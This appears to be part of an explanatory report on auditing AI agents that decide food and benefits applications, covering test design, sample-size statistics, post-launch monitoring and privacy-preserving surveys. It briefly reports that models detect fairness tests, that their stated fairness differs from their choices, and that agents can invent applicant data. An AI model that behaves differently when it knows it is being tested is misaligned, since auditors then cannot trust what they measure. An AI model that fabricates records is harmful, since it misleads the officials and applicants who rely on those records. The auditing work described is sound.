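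An audit of an AI agent needs repeated conversations, because the agent may respond differently to the same facts. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 806 tasks, pairing each task with several simulated users who differed in traits such as trust and willingness to share information. In most fields, all versions of a conversation began with the same question and first reply, so that later differences would be easier to trace to the user. The researchers also checked that the simulated users stayed in character and kept to the facts. Auditors need the same checks, because a simulated Nasra who invents a birth certificate would spoil the test.

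Deng and colleagues found that a model could perform a task well without meeting the user's needs. A model's results in one field were also a poor guide to its results in another. MiniMax M3 had the highest task score of all 20 models in health consultations and the lowest in customer service, so a programme has to test an agent on the programme's own cases.

For each run, the auditors should check the database as well as the conversation and score these outcomes separately:

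| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | An entitled applicant gets nothing |
| Wrong grant | An unentitled applicant gets more than the interim help the policy allows |
| Invented data | Any entry that neither the applicant nor a source supplied |
| Unanswered case | The conversation or file ends with no decision and nobody responsible for it |
| Useful escalation | An official with authority receives the missing facts and a list of what the agent has tried |
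| Time to help | Days until the applicant has food, including time spent on needless trips |

A single combined score would let fast, correct answers for ordinary applicants make up for invented data in Nasra's file.

### Lessons from paired tests

Most published tests of this kind cover race, gender or country of origin. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), for example, used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched on details such as income and credit score but differed in the applicant's race. The results of these tests reveal little about how systems treat people without papers, but the same methods can be used to find out.

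Random variation can look like discrimination when an audit compares many groups with only two repeated runs. The range of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, even if the model treats everyone alike, so a gap across six groups should be compared with the range of six repeated runs of one applicant. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on invented applicants for jobs, loans and medical care, changing only the name to suggest a different race or gender. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two runs of the same case. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as a sign of substantial unfairness, although it is close to what chance would produce.

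After this correction, the only effect across 7,909 decisions was a small one in some of the hiring tests, where names suggesting white men scored lowest. Morla and colleagues also recorded how often a model asked for more information. An audit of how a system treats people who fit none of its categories needs this measure, because the system can burden one group with extra requests even if it eventually approves everyone.

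A model may also detect that it is being tested. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models. When applications were identical except for the name, the models always ranked them equally. When the researchers asked an open question about what such a request was for, 89 per cent of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. That figure fell to 2 per cent when the names were mixed among applications of varying quality.

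None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. Applicants listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race. Auditors should therefore shuffle the order of applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size to test whether their method would find them. The method measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell a difference of 0.10 from none. Auditors of the food programme could do the same by adding invented birth dates to logs and counting how many their reviewers catch.

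A model's statements about fairness can't replace tests of its choices. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that models generated statements that gender should not influence immigration decisions, yet slightly favoured women when choosing between applicants. Fair treatment of one group also doesn't show how a model treats another. A model may treat Black and white applicants alike when their papers are complete, but refuse everyone whose nationality field is blank.

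### How many cases to test

If 0.5 per cent of applications are misfit cases, a random sample of 1,000 contains about five. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 20 per cent of misfit applicants. The chance that all five get the right answer is 0.8⁵, about 33 per cent, so about a third of such audits would find no errors in the misfit cases. A random sample would need about 60,000 applications to include 300 misfit cases.

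The auditors should therefore oversample misfit cases, including far more of them than a random sample would. They can pull files with a blank nationality or conflicting birth years, and invent applicants to cover kinds of cases missing from the files.

They must then undo the oversampling when they report an overall rate. Suppose they check 500 misfit files and find 100 errors, then check 500 ordinary files and find five. The raw error rate is 10.5 per cent, but the estimate for all applications is

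0.005 × 20% + 0.995 × 1% ≈ 1.1%

The report should give the 20 per cent rate for misfit cases beside this overall figure.

Auditors who find no failures may still have missed a low failure rate. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. After 300 clean tests, auditors can rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. When no test fails, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. In a programme with 10,000 applications a day, 50 of them from people who fit none of the categories, a 1 per cent failure rate among those 50 would still mean about 125 failures in 250 working days.

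Repeating one applicant's conversation adds less information than testing a new applicant. If an audit runs ten conversations for each of 30 invented applicants, and half of the variation in results comes from differences between applicants, the 300 conversations are worth about 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent tests. If there are no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 5.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for 300 independent tests.

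### Monitoring after launch

Tests before launch cannot reveal problems that arise later, such as a broken scanner or a new rule at another office. The World Bank recommends tracking how many people in at-risk groups enrol, how many use the system and how many are refused, and changing the design if the evidence supports it. A programme can often group cases by problem, such as "no birth certificate" or "failed scan", without recording who is stateless.

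| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by problem and district | A jump after a software update | More unentitled people applied |
| Overrides per 100 failed checks | Almost none, although checks keep failing | People succeed on a later attempt |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | A high or rising rate | Only people with strong cases appeal |
| Errors in a random sample of refusals without an appeal | More than a few per cent | Reviewers disagree about the law |

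Cancelling records can inflate a programme's success rate by removing people from the denominator, as it did when Jharkhand cancelled unlinked ration cards. The programme should keep counting everyone who was enrolled at launch until it knows what happened to them.

The World Bank's guide gives no threshold for suspending a check, but a programme can work one out from its normal variation. Suppose each of 50 districts handles 200 applications a day and normally refuses four of them (2 per cent). By chance alone, a district will refuse ten or more on about 0.7 per cent of days. If ten refusals set off an alarm, the 50 districts together would produce a false alarm roughly every three days, which is tolerable if the alarm only prompts a supervisor to look. Two such days in a row in the same district would happen by chance about once in 360 working days across the whole country, so a second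 consecutive alarm could suspend the check automatically.

Misfit cases are too rare for daily counts to be useful, since each district would see about one a day. Monthly totals work better, combined with a rule that a single serious case, such as an eligible family left without food, starts an investigation at once.

Suspending a check should mean that people who fail it are no longer refused. The shops keep giving out food, and the software keeps recording results so that engineers can find the fault. Someone must have the authority to suspend a check without waiting for a minister. In Jharkhand, suspending reconciliation took almost four months.

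### Who may audit

An agency's own staff have the best access but also a reason to find few problems. Outside auditors are more independent but usually need the agency to give them data. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, gave outside auditors data and documents on an algorithm it used for student grants. The auditors found that the algorithm had a discriminatory impact.

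Such audits are rare in many of the countries where people most often lack official documents. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) found only a handful of independent audits of AI systems in use in the Global South over the past decade. It found no fully published audits in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. The three academic audits it found in South Asia were all in India, and all examined commercial software tools rather than public systems in use.

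Affected people can run some tests themselves. Tucker points to audits designed for users with few technical skills, but adds that companies often don't let outsiders examine their data and systems. A contract for benefits software should therefore guarantee auditors access to a test copy and to the logs.

A test copy does not include the clerks and call centres. In GAO's test, two insurance brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre and got it to accept applications with invalid Social Security numbers, which a test of the website alone would have missed. But a charity that sent false applications to a live system might break the law, so it needs written permission first. Auditors also need to protect people who tell them about bribes, as Rahman and colleagues stress.

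### Measuring outcomes without making a list

An auditor can use invented applicants to test how software handles statelessness, without compiling a list of real stateless people that could endanger them. Where the subject is politically sensitive, the World Bank suggests a neutral measure, such as the share of residents able to enrol in and use the ID system. This is safer, but a system could reach 98 per cent of residents and still leave out every stateless person in the country.

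Survey interviewers can ask people about their experiences instead of their status, for example whether an office has ever turned them away for lack of papers. They should not record names or ID numbers. Paralegals can share totals without sharing their case files, although a court or the police might still demand the files.

If even an anonymous answer could be dangerous, a survey can use randomised response, a method that grew out of a 1965 paper by the statistician Stanley Warner. In one version, each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer "yes" whatever the truth, and on tails they answer honestly. If 530 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 500 of them did so because their coin landed heads. The other 30 come from the roughly 500 who answered honestly, so an estimated 6 per cent of people are stateless. Someone who obtained the answers would learn little, because a person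 who said "yes" would have only an 11 per cent chance of being stateless.

The coin also makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to about 12 per cent. Matching the precision of a direct question would take about 18 times as many people. The method is therefore useful where a large share of an area's residents may be stateless, but not for finding a few families in a city.

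Published totals can still identify people. If a table shows that a village has three stateless households, the neighbours will know which ones. Auditors can combine small areas until every figure covers more than a few families, and ask the community before publishing anything. In some places, even a regional total could draw hostile attention to a minority, and auditors should leave it out.
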